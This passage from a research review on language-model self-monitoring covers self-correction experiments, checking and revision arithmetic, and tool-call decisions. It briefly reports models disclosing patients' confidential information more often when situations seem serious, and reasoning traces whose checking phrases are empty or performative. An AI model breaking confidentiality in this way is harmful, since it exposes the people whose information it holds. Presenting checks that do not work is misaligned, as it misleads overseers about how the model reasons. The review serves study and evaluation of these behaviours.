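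The models acted appropriately in 94 percent of the high-stakes cases and 83 percent of the low-stakes ones, but the gap was more than 20 percentage points in 43 of the 144 combinations of model, domain and value. The model did better when the stakes were high in 38 of these combinations and worse in the other five. Llama 3.1 70B followed the rule on medical honesty in every high-stakes case but in only 9 percent of the low-stakes ones.

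Higher stakes had the opposite effect on medical confidentiality, where 10 of the 12 models did worse. Gemma 3 27B kept patients' information private in 92.5 percent of the low-stakes cases and 30 percent of the high-stakes ones, although neither version was serious enough to justify disclosure under the codes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that models disclose more when the situation looks more serious, which fits both results. This tendency helps models follow rules that require openness but leads them to break confidentiality.

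The average gap between high and low stakes was similar with each judge, at 9 to 11 points. But one of the most dramatic results, a 78-point gap on keeping institutional secrets in national security, appeared only when the panel judged. GPT-5.6 Luna, judging alone, found no gap. No practising professional checked the rules or scenarios, and some doctors might disagree that a trivial omission calls for the same openness as a grave one.

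Models in these experiments mostly failed to respond to penalties that should have changed their decisions, yet in the experiments on stated stakes they often responded to descriptions of harm that should have made no difference. One reason may be that training text contains many stories in which people act differently because someone is in danger, and far fewer in which they apply a scoring rule. The comparison is loose, however, because the experiments measured different behaviour, and disclosing a secret because a patient is at risk has little to do with doubting one's own answer.

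None of these experiments shows whether a model that recognises a serious situation becomes more careful about its facts. To test that, researchers could present the same dosing question as part of a pub quiz and as a request from a children's ward, then compare how often the model abstains, redoes the calculation or looks up the rate.

### Stakes and merit

Judging what is at stake is different from judging which option is better. Someone comparing two research proposals may know that a bad choice would waste a year's funding and still have no idea which proposal to choose.

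*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgments of merit by showing them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the test included only pairs on which they had a strong preference. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them on 60 percent of the pairs, while another experienced researcher would agree on an estimated 77 percent.

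With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would reach 60 percent about one time in 25, so the score is only modest evidence that Fable 5 can do better than chance. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and questioned whether Fable 5 had reasoned enough to give a considered opinion. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust the model's judgment of which research is worth doing. It doesn't show whether the model would recognise a decision that is worth rechecking.

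## Experiments that ask models to check and revise their work

A model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones should be able to improve the bad ones by reviewing them. Researchers test this with a loop of three prompts that ask the model to answer a question, criticise its answer, and answer again with the criticism in view. Some experiments skip the criticism and just ask the model to reconsider.

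How much a model can achieve by checking and revising its work depends on the information its criticism is based on. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only the question and its own text. In other experiments, it also receives the result of running its code, a page from a search engine, or the known right answer.

### What a round of revision does to accuracy

Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and f the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision then turns (1 − p)r of all the answers from wrong to right and pf from right to wrong, so

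change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pf

If a model initially answers 80% of questions correctly (p = 0.8), and revision corrects 30% of its wrong answers (r = 0.3) but spoils 10% of its right ones (f = 0.1), then revision corrects 6 answers in every 100 and spoils 8. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Revision raises accuracy only when p is below r/(r + f), which is 0.75 here.

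Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the calculation to repeated rounds. If r and f stay constant, accuracy after t rounds is

p* + (1 − r − f)ᵗ(p − p*), where p* = r/(r + f)

In the example, accuracy falls from 80 to 78 to 76.8 percent and settles at 75. A model that started at 50 percent would rise to the same 75. The predicted curves closely matched the results of five rounds of revision by eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo. If f is zero, p* is 1, so a model that never changes a right answer to a wrong one will eventually get everything right, even if it rarely corrects a wrong one.

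### Early gains that depended on the right answer

Several research groups reported in 2023 that models improved considerably by revising their answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that two of these methods relied on the right answer, which a model would not normally have. After each round, the program compared the model's answer with the right one and stopped if they matched. Right answers were therefore never revised, which forces f to zero. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this comparison.

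| Model and test | First answer | After up to two rounds, stopping at the right answer | After two rounds without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The common-sense questions have five options each. Someone who knew only that an answer was wrong, and picked a new option at random each time, would fix half the errors in two rounds. This would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 88 percent, so most of its gain with help required no insight into its mistakes.

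Without help, accuracy after two rounds was lower for all four models on every test they took. Some drops were small. GPT-4 answered only 200 common-sense questions, so its fall from 82 to 80 percent amounts to four answers. The wording of the prompt also mattered. The prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. With more neutral prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell less, but none improved it.

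Huang and colleagues identified two other sources of inflated gains. In one earlier experiment, researchers asked a model to write text using a list of 20 to 30 concepts, but made clear only at the revision stage that the text had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts covered 82 percent of the concepts, and revision lowered the figure to 75 percent. Researchers had also compared revision, which takes several calls to the model, with a single answer. A majority vote over three answers uses as many calls as one round of revision, and it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics from 76.7 to 82.5 percent.

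In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same faults across the wider literature up to May 2024. They concluded that no major study had shown successful intrinsic self-correction on general tasks in a fair comparison. Models could usually improve an answer given reliable feedback, but they were poor at producing it themselves. Kamoi and colleagues also objected to methods that search the web only while revising. The model could have searched before its first answer, so a gain may show only that searching helps.

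### Tasks that gain from a second look

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one to begin with. One reply is that some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the Game of 24, for example, finding a way to combine four numbers to make 24 takes trial and error, but checking a solution takes one line of arithmetic. Kamoi and colleagues add tasks that split into separate parts, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

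Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose their tasks with this in mind and tested five models without outside feedback. Their clearest result comes from SAT, a logic problem in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Revision raised Mistral Large's score from 35 to 65 percent, DeepSeek V3.1's from 79 to 93 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100 percent.

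They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks. Averaged over the five models, revision added 16 points on zebra puzzles (working out who lives in which house from a set of clues), 13 on puzzles about who is lying, 13 on arithmetic with times and 10 on counting objects. It lowered scores by 4 points on recommending films, 3 on spotting sarcasm and between 2 and 3 on questions about sport. Two other language models rated how easy it is to check answers to each task, and tasks rated easier to check tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.65). However, zebra puzzles gained the most despite a rating of 36 out of 100, and a task on matching brackets gained only 3 points despite a rating of 83.

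Word games gave mixed results. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on about 99 percent of turns instead of choosing which clues to revise, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

To keep the comparison fair, Stav and colleagues added no new facts about the task at the revision stage. But for the open-ended questions, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", and only the later prompts included instructions to examine the logic. For SAT, only the checking prompt included instructions to work through the clauses step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model reasoning at length for the first time. A comparison with majority voting would have helped to settle this, but the experiment did not include one.

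### The balance of repairs and damage

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested one round of revision with 29 open models on yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics, and problems about inferring causes from correlations. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. Zhang counted the answers that changed in each direction, as did Stav and colleagues, so r and f can be calculated for both studies. The break-even column gives r/(r + f), the initial accuracy above which revision lowers accuracy.

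| Experiment | Model and test | Right at first (p) | Repaired (r) | Spoiled (f) | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 49.7% | 6.1% | 89% | +30.3 |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple-choice) | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 88% | +1.1 |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, same test | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34% | −0.5 |
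| Stav and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 17.3% | 63.0% | 22% | +6.5 |
| Zhang | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Zhang | Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it had so many more right answers to begin with. It corrected 122 answers but changed 159 from right to wrong.

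A gain in accuracy is also weak evidence of self-knowledge. DeepSeek V3.1 gained 6.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam even though it changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had so few right answers to lose. The Llama 8B result looks suspicious for another reason, which is that its initial score was only 17.4 percent. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Command R7B, a model of about the same size, solved 88 percent of school mathematics problems from the same test. The difference suggests that Llama had little opportunity to reason in its first attempt.

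Better models have a harder time gaining accuracy from revision. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8 percent of its errors on mathematics problems, while a stronger DeepSeek model repaired only 16.7 percent. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. However, DeepSeek got 94 percent of the 500 problems right, so its repair rate rests on about five repairs out of 30 errors. The break-even point is firmer evidence of the difficulty than the difference in repair rates. At 94 percent accuracy and that repair rate, revision raises DeepSeek's accuracy only if it spoils fewer than 1.1 percent of right answers. For GPT-3.5, at 66 percent accuracy, the limit is about 14 percent.

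One way to limit the damage is to revise only some answers. In Zhang's mathematics prompt, the model had to keep its previous answer unless it could point to a concrete contradiction. Zhang also trained a classifier, called a gate, to decide from the first answer alone whether to ask for a revision. The gate used signals such as the model's confidence and the format of its answer. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 percent with its first answers, 72.3 percent when it always revised, and 86.0 percent with the gate. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the gate scored only 0.6 points higher than revising every answer. For one model on the causal problems, the gate blocked every useful revision, so accuracy stayed at 56 percent when revising every answer would have raised it to 84 percent.

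Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the questions used to tune each gate were separate from those used to test it. The results do fit the theory of when a check is worth making. A gate needs to predict whether revision will help, and low confidence isn't enough to predict this, since a doubtful answer may stay wrong however many times the model tries.

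### Recovery from planted errors

Phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" often appear in a model's written reasoning. This kind of checking needs no second prompt, so the negative results from 2023 may not apply to it. Silver and colleagues tested it by planting errors. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a math problem. Another model then altered this text, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division. The original model continued from the altered version as if the text were its own.

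| Model | Solved without a planted error | Solved after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

The figures are for school mathematics. R1 and QwQ are reasoning models. R1 lost only 7 points when errors were planted, and its high score without them shows that it rarely abandons a correct solution. Llama and Qwen also recovered fairly often, although their developers had not presented them as reasoning models. QwQ's recovery depended on the style of the text, and it solved only 24.0 percent of the problems when another model had written the opening.

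A right final answer doesn't establish that the model noticed a planted error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes models that correct the error from those that silently bypass it and still reach the right answer. The two outcomes are equally good for the user, but only correction is evidence of monitoring. Models corrected the error, explicitly or implicitly, in 27 percent of the paper's continuations.

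The planted errors may also be easier to catch than a model's own. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, a problem states that overtime is paid at 1.2 times the normal rate, and the altered solution uses 1.5. Llama caught this by going back to the problem. A model's own mistake was a likely continuation when the model wrote it, and it may seem just as likely when the model rereads it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they planted were probably unlike those the models would make themselves. Training on planted errors doesn't seem to make models as good at catching their own, according to *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025).

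So the older negative result still applies in part when models correct errors within their written reasoning. A strong reasoning model can catch an error that conflicts with the problem or with its own later calculations, without ruining much of its correct work. There is less evidence that it can find errors that it tends to judge as correct.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), which tested four open models, traces most failures to a lack of monitoring while the model writes. When the researchers inserted expressions of doubt into the reasoning, the models tended to turn away from the wrong path, but they seldom expressed doubt at the right moment on their own. Even when the location of the error was known, the models solved fewer than 40 percent of the problems.

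Studies disagree about how much it helps a model to know where its error is. In Li's experiment, hints about the error's location made all three models worse. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports improvements of 15 to 31 percent from a different procedure. The model writes its reasoning in separate steps, finds the faulty one, and starts again from the last correct step. An outside source tells it which final answers are wrong. The results may differ because restarting removes the faulty text, whereas a hint leaves it in the context, where it continues to influence what the model writes.

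### Small models with the answer in hand

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) made the task easier still by showing eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, their own wrong reasoning together with the right answer. Each model wrote a hint meant to help without giving the answer away, then retried the question with that hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so f was zero and the change was almost bound to be positive. The experiment also didn't test retries without a hint, which would have fixed some errors on their own.

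Longer hints went with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't find its mistake when given the answer is unlikely to find it without the answer, though they caution against extending the result to large models. Their argument is plausible for the models tested, but writing a useful hint that doesn't reveal the answer takes teaching skill, so a model could identify its mistake and still write a poor hint.

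### Phrases that sound like checking

Some language models often appear to check their work in their written reasoning. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "reconsider". These phrases appeared in 96 percent of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73 percent from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2 percent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These counts don't show whether the checks had any effect.

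In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer in their reasoning, using five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90 percent of the passages after the first answer confirmed the answer already given, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. These passages took up 17 to 48 percent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

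The gain is small, but Huang and colleagues found losses. When most first answers are right, a good check should usually confirm them. The measure also leaves out errors that a model catches before giving its first answer, and R1 recovered from planted errors at that stage. The models' allocation of effort is harder to defend, because they rechecked more on easy problems than on difficult ones, and a check is of little use when it is unlikely to change the answer.

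To find out whether individual steps matter, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, changed the numbers in a step slightly and measured the effect on the probability of the model's final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The score for a step is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½(|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

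The second condition is important for checks because a check that follows correct steps agrees with them and gives the model no reason to change its answer. When the earlier numbers are altered, a correct check contradicts them, and a model that uses the check should recover. In one example, the model ignored such a check and gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 had scores of 0.005 or less, meaning they had almost no effect. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, and only some were self-checks.

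*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked the answer's probability through 1,704 steps that the researchers had flagged as empty, and the model's preferred answer did not change during any of them. Because the researchers had selected these steps as suspect, the result supports their flagging method but doesn't show what share of all checks are empty. Together with the results for R1, it suggests that the same words can accompany a working check in one place and an empty one in another, so a reader can't tell from the text which kind it is.

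### When the checker shares the mistake

Lu and colleagues also had models judge finished solutions as correct or incorrect. If the checker rejects a solution, the solver can try again until one passes. With enough attempts, accuracy approaches the share of accepted solutions that are right, so they define

gain = (share of accepted solutions that are right) − (solver's accuracy)

A checker that passes 90 percent of right solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones, like the check in the example of rational metareasoning, would raise accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. If it also passed 90 percent of wrong solutions, accuracy would stay at 80 percent. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the solver is useless, even though it would be right about most solutions.

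Across nine tests, models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checks by models of other families. The gain was smaller when the solver and checker produced more similar solutions. More accurate solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by closely related models. Lu and colleagues suggest that models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that reasoning models have often already checked a solution by the time they finish it. These explanations are compatible, because the errors that remain after a model's own checks are the ones those checks can't catch.

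Checking step by step doesn't necessarily help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that the first step to look wrong may come well after the step that caused the error. In the dosing example, a model that recalls 25 milligrams per kilogram instead of 15 will calculate 350 milligrams, and the arithmetic will be correct. If the conflict only appears when a later step compares this with a maximum dose of 300, the model might change the total to 300 and leave the wrong rate in place. A model from another family might recall the right rate, but if both models learned the wrong one from similar text, both will give 350.

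## Experiments on when models call tools

When rereading an answer can't reveal a mistake, a model has to detect that it needs outside information and call a tool to get it. It can go wrong by answering without a tool when it needed one, or by calling a tool for something it could have done itself.

### Three runs of every question

Wu and colleagues, who divided the decision to call a tool into need, utility and affordability, used the most direct design. Each model answered every question once without a tool, once with an instruction to use it, and once with a free choice. The first run showed whether the model could answer without the tool, and comparing it with the second showed whether the tool helped. The researchers could then sort the model's choices in the third run into needed calls, needless calls and missed calls.

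The table shows results for five of the seven models on 500 requests to describe people and things mentioned in real chats. The tool was a web search, and scores run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the better score from the first two runs for each question.

| Model | Without search | Always searching | Model's own choice | Questions searched by choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
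| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither chose when to search. GPT-OSS-120B chose fairly well, scoring 0.72, while searching on a random 30 percent of the questions would have given it about 0.66. GPT-5.5 searched about as often but gained nothing.

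The hindsight column makes the models look worse than they are. If a model's score on a question varies from run to run, the better of two runs will on average beat either one, even when the tool makes no difference. GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably due to chance rather than bad decisions.

Before mentioning tools, Wu and colleagues also asked each model whether it could answer without help. GPT-OSS-120B's replies largely matched its later tool calls. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after replying that it needed no help, and Llama's calls bore little relation to its replies.

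Calling a tool too often can lower accuracy, even when the tool is a calculator that is free and always right. Several models called the calculator for nearly every multiplication, including the ones they could do alone. On word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B called it 97 percent of the time and got 2 percent of the answers right. The model often failed to use the calculator properly, so limiting its calls to 20 percent of the problems raised its accuracy to 14 percent.

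Models differ in whether they mostly make needless tool calls or miss needed ones. Cheng and colleagues judged whether each model needed a tool by its own record over ten attempts. They found that Qwen3-8B made a needless call on 38.2 percent of arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B missed a needed call on 39.0 percent. The more common error can also change with the subject. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B missed needed calls (17.9 percent) more often than it made needless ones (13.2 percent).

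### Telling models to use tools sparingly

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a test in which the need for a tool rises with difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might involve trillion-scale arithmetic or a fictional person about whom only the tool has information. With no instructions about when to use tools, six open models each made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy ones.

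Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive did reduce calls, but on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task. Sun and colleagues say this pattern holds across model sizes, but their figures for Llama 3.3 70B don't fit it. That model made 0.34 to 0.51 fewer calls per task, and its accuracy rose slightly on easy and medium tasks and barely changed on hard ones.

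Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool gave mixed results. Qwen3-14B became more selective about calling tools on easy tasks, but Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 percent because it wrote that it was going to call a tool and then never produced a valid call. The drop is therefore little evidence of how well Llama judged whether it needed a tool.

Stating the exact penalty for a tool call may work better than a general warning. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 200 questions and lost points for each call. When the prompt stated a penalty of 0.05 per call, its average score was 0.154 higher than when it worked unaided. Part of the gain came from a fix for badly formatted calls that was not applied to the unaided runs.

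### Python on school mathematics

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models each GSM8K problem eight times without a tool and eight times with the option of running Python code. They labeled a problem simple for a given model if it got at least half of the first eight attempts right, and complex otherwise. They counted any tool call on a simple problem as overuse. This is a loose standard, since a tool could easily help with a problem that a model gets wrong half the time.

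The last column below pools the two groups, using the number of problems in each.

| Model | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Accuracy change, simple | Accuracy change, complex | Accuracy change, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −4.3 | +5.8 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | −11.5 | +51.0 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | −5.1 | +11.1 | −4.6 |
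| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | −16.8 | +35.9 | −9.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −5.0 | +28.4 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.58 | −49.2 | −14.4 | −43.2 |

The models' call rates depended little on problem difficulty. Gemini 3 ran code almost as often on problems it could solve as on problems it couldn't, and GPT-5.2 rarely ran code on either.

### Whether tools hurt on easy questions

Zeng and colleagues also conclude that tools lower accuracy on simple problems. But they used the same eight runs to select the simple problems and to measure accuracy without the tool. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem. If it succeeds at least four times out of eight, the problem counts as simple, and the average score is 61 percent. Eight more attempts without a tool would average 50 percent, which looks like a loss of 11 points. If it succeeds fewer than four times, the problem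 counts as complex, and the average score is 31 percent, so the same new attempts seem to show a gain of 19 points. A second set of runs without the tool would have measured this regression to the mean, but Zeng and colleagues did not include one and do not discuss the issue.

How much this matters depends on whether the eight attempts at each problem are independent. If they are, the effect is small here, because most simple problems had nearly perfect scores. GPT-5.2 averaged 99.3 percent on them, so luck can explain less than 1 point of its 4.3-point fall. The effect could be much larger if attempts at the same problem tended to fail together, for instance because of a faulty connection to the model. Gemini's results look suspiciously like this. It scored 12 percent on 196 supposedly complex school problems without Python and 63 percent with it, while its score on the simple ones dropped.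 Pooling all the problems removes the selection effect and shrinks Gemini's loss from 11.5 points to 2.2.

Another sign of trouble is that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 36 percent of the problems without the tool, which is far too low for a model of its ability. Its apparent gain of 33 points from Python therefore probably reflects a fault in the prompt or the marking.

Most of the models still lost some accuracy over all the problems, so selection does not fully explain the drop. The calls don't fully explain it either. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with competition problems, R1 lost 24 points on the 13 problems it had found simple, while making only 0.13 calls per problem. Even if every call had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the calls would account for at most 13 points. Offering a tool also changes the prompt, which might disturb a model's reasoning whether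 or not it makes a call.

A separate analysis in the same paper largely avoids the selection problem. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each question 1,024 times without a tool, so that luck would have little effect on the measured accuracy, and compared the results with eight new attempts with Python. Qwen3-8B did worse with Python on questions it could solve more than about 80 percent of the time alone. Two Llama models did worse with Python at every level of difficulty. So the claim holds for some models, though the size of the losses in the main experiment is unreliable. Researchers could offer the tool and then block every call to test whether the calls themselves lower accuracy.

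### Two proposed causes of overuse

Zeng and colleagues attribute overuse partly to an "epistemic illusion", in which models underestimate what they know. Their evidence is that calls did not become rarer as a model's success rate without tools rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it got right more than 90 percent of the time, and it often made none on questions it almost never got right. This is what one would expect from a model that misjudges its ability, but a model that judged its ability well and ignored the judgment would behave the same way. (Measurements inside the network bear on which of these is true.)

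To correct the illusion, they used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Each pair contrasted a solution that used few calls with one that used many. Calls fell by 22.7 percent for Qwen3-8B and 82.8 percent for ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use Python, and average accuracy rose by 1 and 3 percent. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 competition problems fell from 43 to 33 percent, a drop of three problems out of 30.

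The success of this training doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because the pairs directly reward making fewer calls, which a model could learn to do without learning anything about its limits. ReTool-32B's calls on the 2024 competition problems also fell from 3.1 to 1.2 per problem, which suggests a general reduction.

The second proposed cause is that training rewards only the final answer, which gives a model no reason to save calls. In reinforcement learning with this reward, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 calls per competition problem to 6.8. Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a different reward. A right answer earned 1 point minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer lost 1 point. If p is the chance of success without a call and q the chance with one call, the call is worth making when

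0.95q − (1 − q) > p − (1 − p), or q > 1.026p

A model that is right 80 percent of the time should therefore make a call only if doing so raises its accuracy to about 82 percent. This small penalty greatly reduced the number of calls. Averaged over three sets of problems, the 7B model cut its calls from 5.1 to 1.7 and lost 1.1 points of accuracy. A 32B model cut its calls from 2.8 to 1.1 and gained 0.9 points.

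This is stronger evidence about cause because the researchers changed the reward and the behaviour then changed, though they also doubled the number of attempts compared at each training step. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a model that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. When training rewarded crops only if the answer needed and used them, 31.4 percent of the model's calls were spurious, compared with 40.7 percent for a similar model rewarded for right answers.

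### Searching for answers that do not exist

A model asked who won the 2030 World Cup should abstain, even after searching, because no search can find the answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain when they should, using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions concerned unknown facts or future events. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out something essential, such as which Georgia the user meant. The researchers paired the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and topic so that a model couldn't tell them apart by style.

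With search, nine models got 68.8 percent of the answerable questions right on average, up from 55.5 percent, but abstained on only 47.7 percent of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7 percent. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes of 24.0 and 12.8 percent, which are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

Most of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2's rose slightly. The benefit of search is therefore much better established than the harm.

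Models were worst at recognising questions with missing information. They abstained on 27.7 percent of these without search and 22.0 percent with it. The nurse's question would be one of these if she left out something the dose depends on.

Extra searching brought little benefit. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit on searches for o4-mini from 0 to 19, most of the improvement on answerable questions came with the first search. Accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while abstention kept falling. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the computation per correct response, but accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point and abstention fell by 1.2 points.

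One likely reason is that web pages mostly record what people know. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time when a search returned only documents of that kind, but less than 20 percent of the time when it returned only documents that seemed to support an answer. This comparison may exaggerate the documents' influence, because questions that many people have called unanswerable are probably easier to recognise as unanswerable. Adding ten documents per question that indicated there was no answer to the search collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, though the search engine may have ranked them too low for the models to see.

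Searching on an unanswerable question isn't always a mistake, because the model may learn from it that nobody has the answer. Answering anyway is a more serious failure, but prompts can reduce it. Telling six models that they could abstain raised abstention from 50.2 to 60.2 percent, and giving examples raised it to 63.4 percent, with a loss of less than 2 points on the answerable questions. These gains are larger than the average loss from search.

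### Judging need and acting on it

A model may call a tool needlessly because it misjudges whether it needs one, or because it judges correctly but doesn't act on that judgment. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, measured the two separately. They first asked each of 18 models which tools a task required, without letting it use any, and then gave it the task with the tools available. The 1,076 tasks were of three kinds. External tasks need a tool, for example to fetch live data, and internal tasks, such as translation, do not. Hybrid tasks combine both, such as asking for the capital of France and today's weather there.

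In each test, the model's score was the overlap between the tools it named or used and the tools the task required. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either one is low.

| Model | External, combined | Hybrid, combined | Internal, combined | Internal, named no tool | Internal, used no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.4 | 51.3 | 72.2 | 94.2% | 58.5% |
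| GPT-5.5 | 95.9 | 63.1 | 44.2 | 68.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.8 | 64.6 | 38.8 | 36.7% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.8 | 55.5 | 22.7 | 32.9% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 97.3 | 58.6 | 21.8 | 44.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.4 | 53.2 | 15.5 | 13.3% | 18.6% |

The high scores on external tasks are weak evidence of good judgment, because a model that always called the available tools would also score well. The internal tasks are a better test of restraint. On 45.5 percent of them, GPT-5.5 correctly said that no tool was required and then called one. Ordinary success rates don't measure this restraint. Qwen3-Max completed 96 percent of the internal tasks, although it named tools for nearly every task in both regions.

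Li and colleagues labelled each task as needing a tool or not, based on six properties, such as whether the task requires live data or very heavy computation. The labels were the same for every model, so a translation counts as internal (needing no tool) even for a model that translates badly. The researchers also ran GPT-5 on every candidate task and kept only those on which its tool use matched the label, which favours GPT-5 on the behaviour that the internal score measures.

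### Failing to recognise a need and being reluctant to act

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a model might make the wrong call. Let H be the share of cases that warrant a call in which the model makes one, and FA the share of other cases in which it makes one anyway. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

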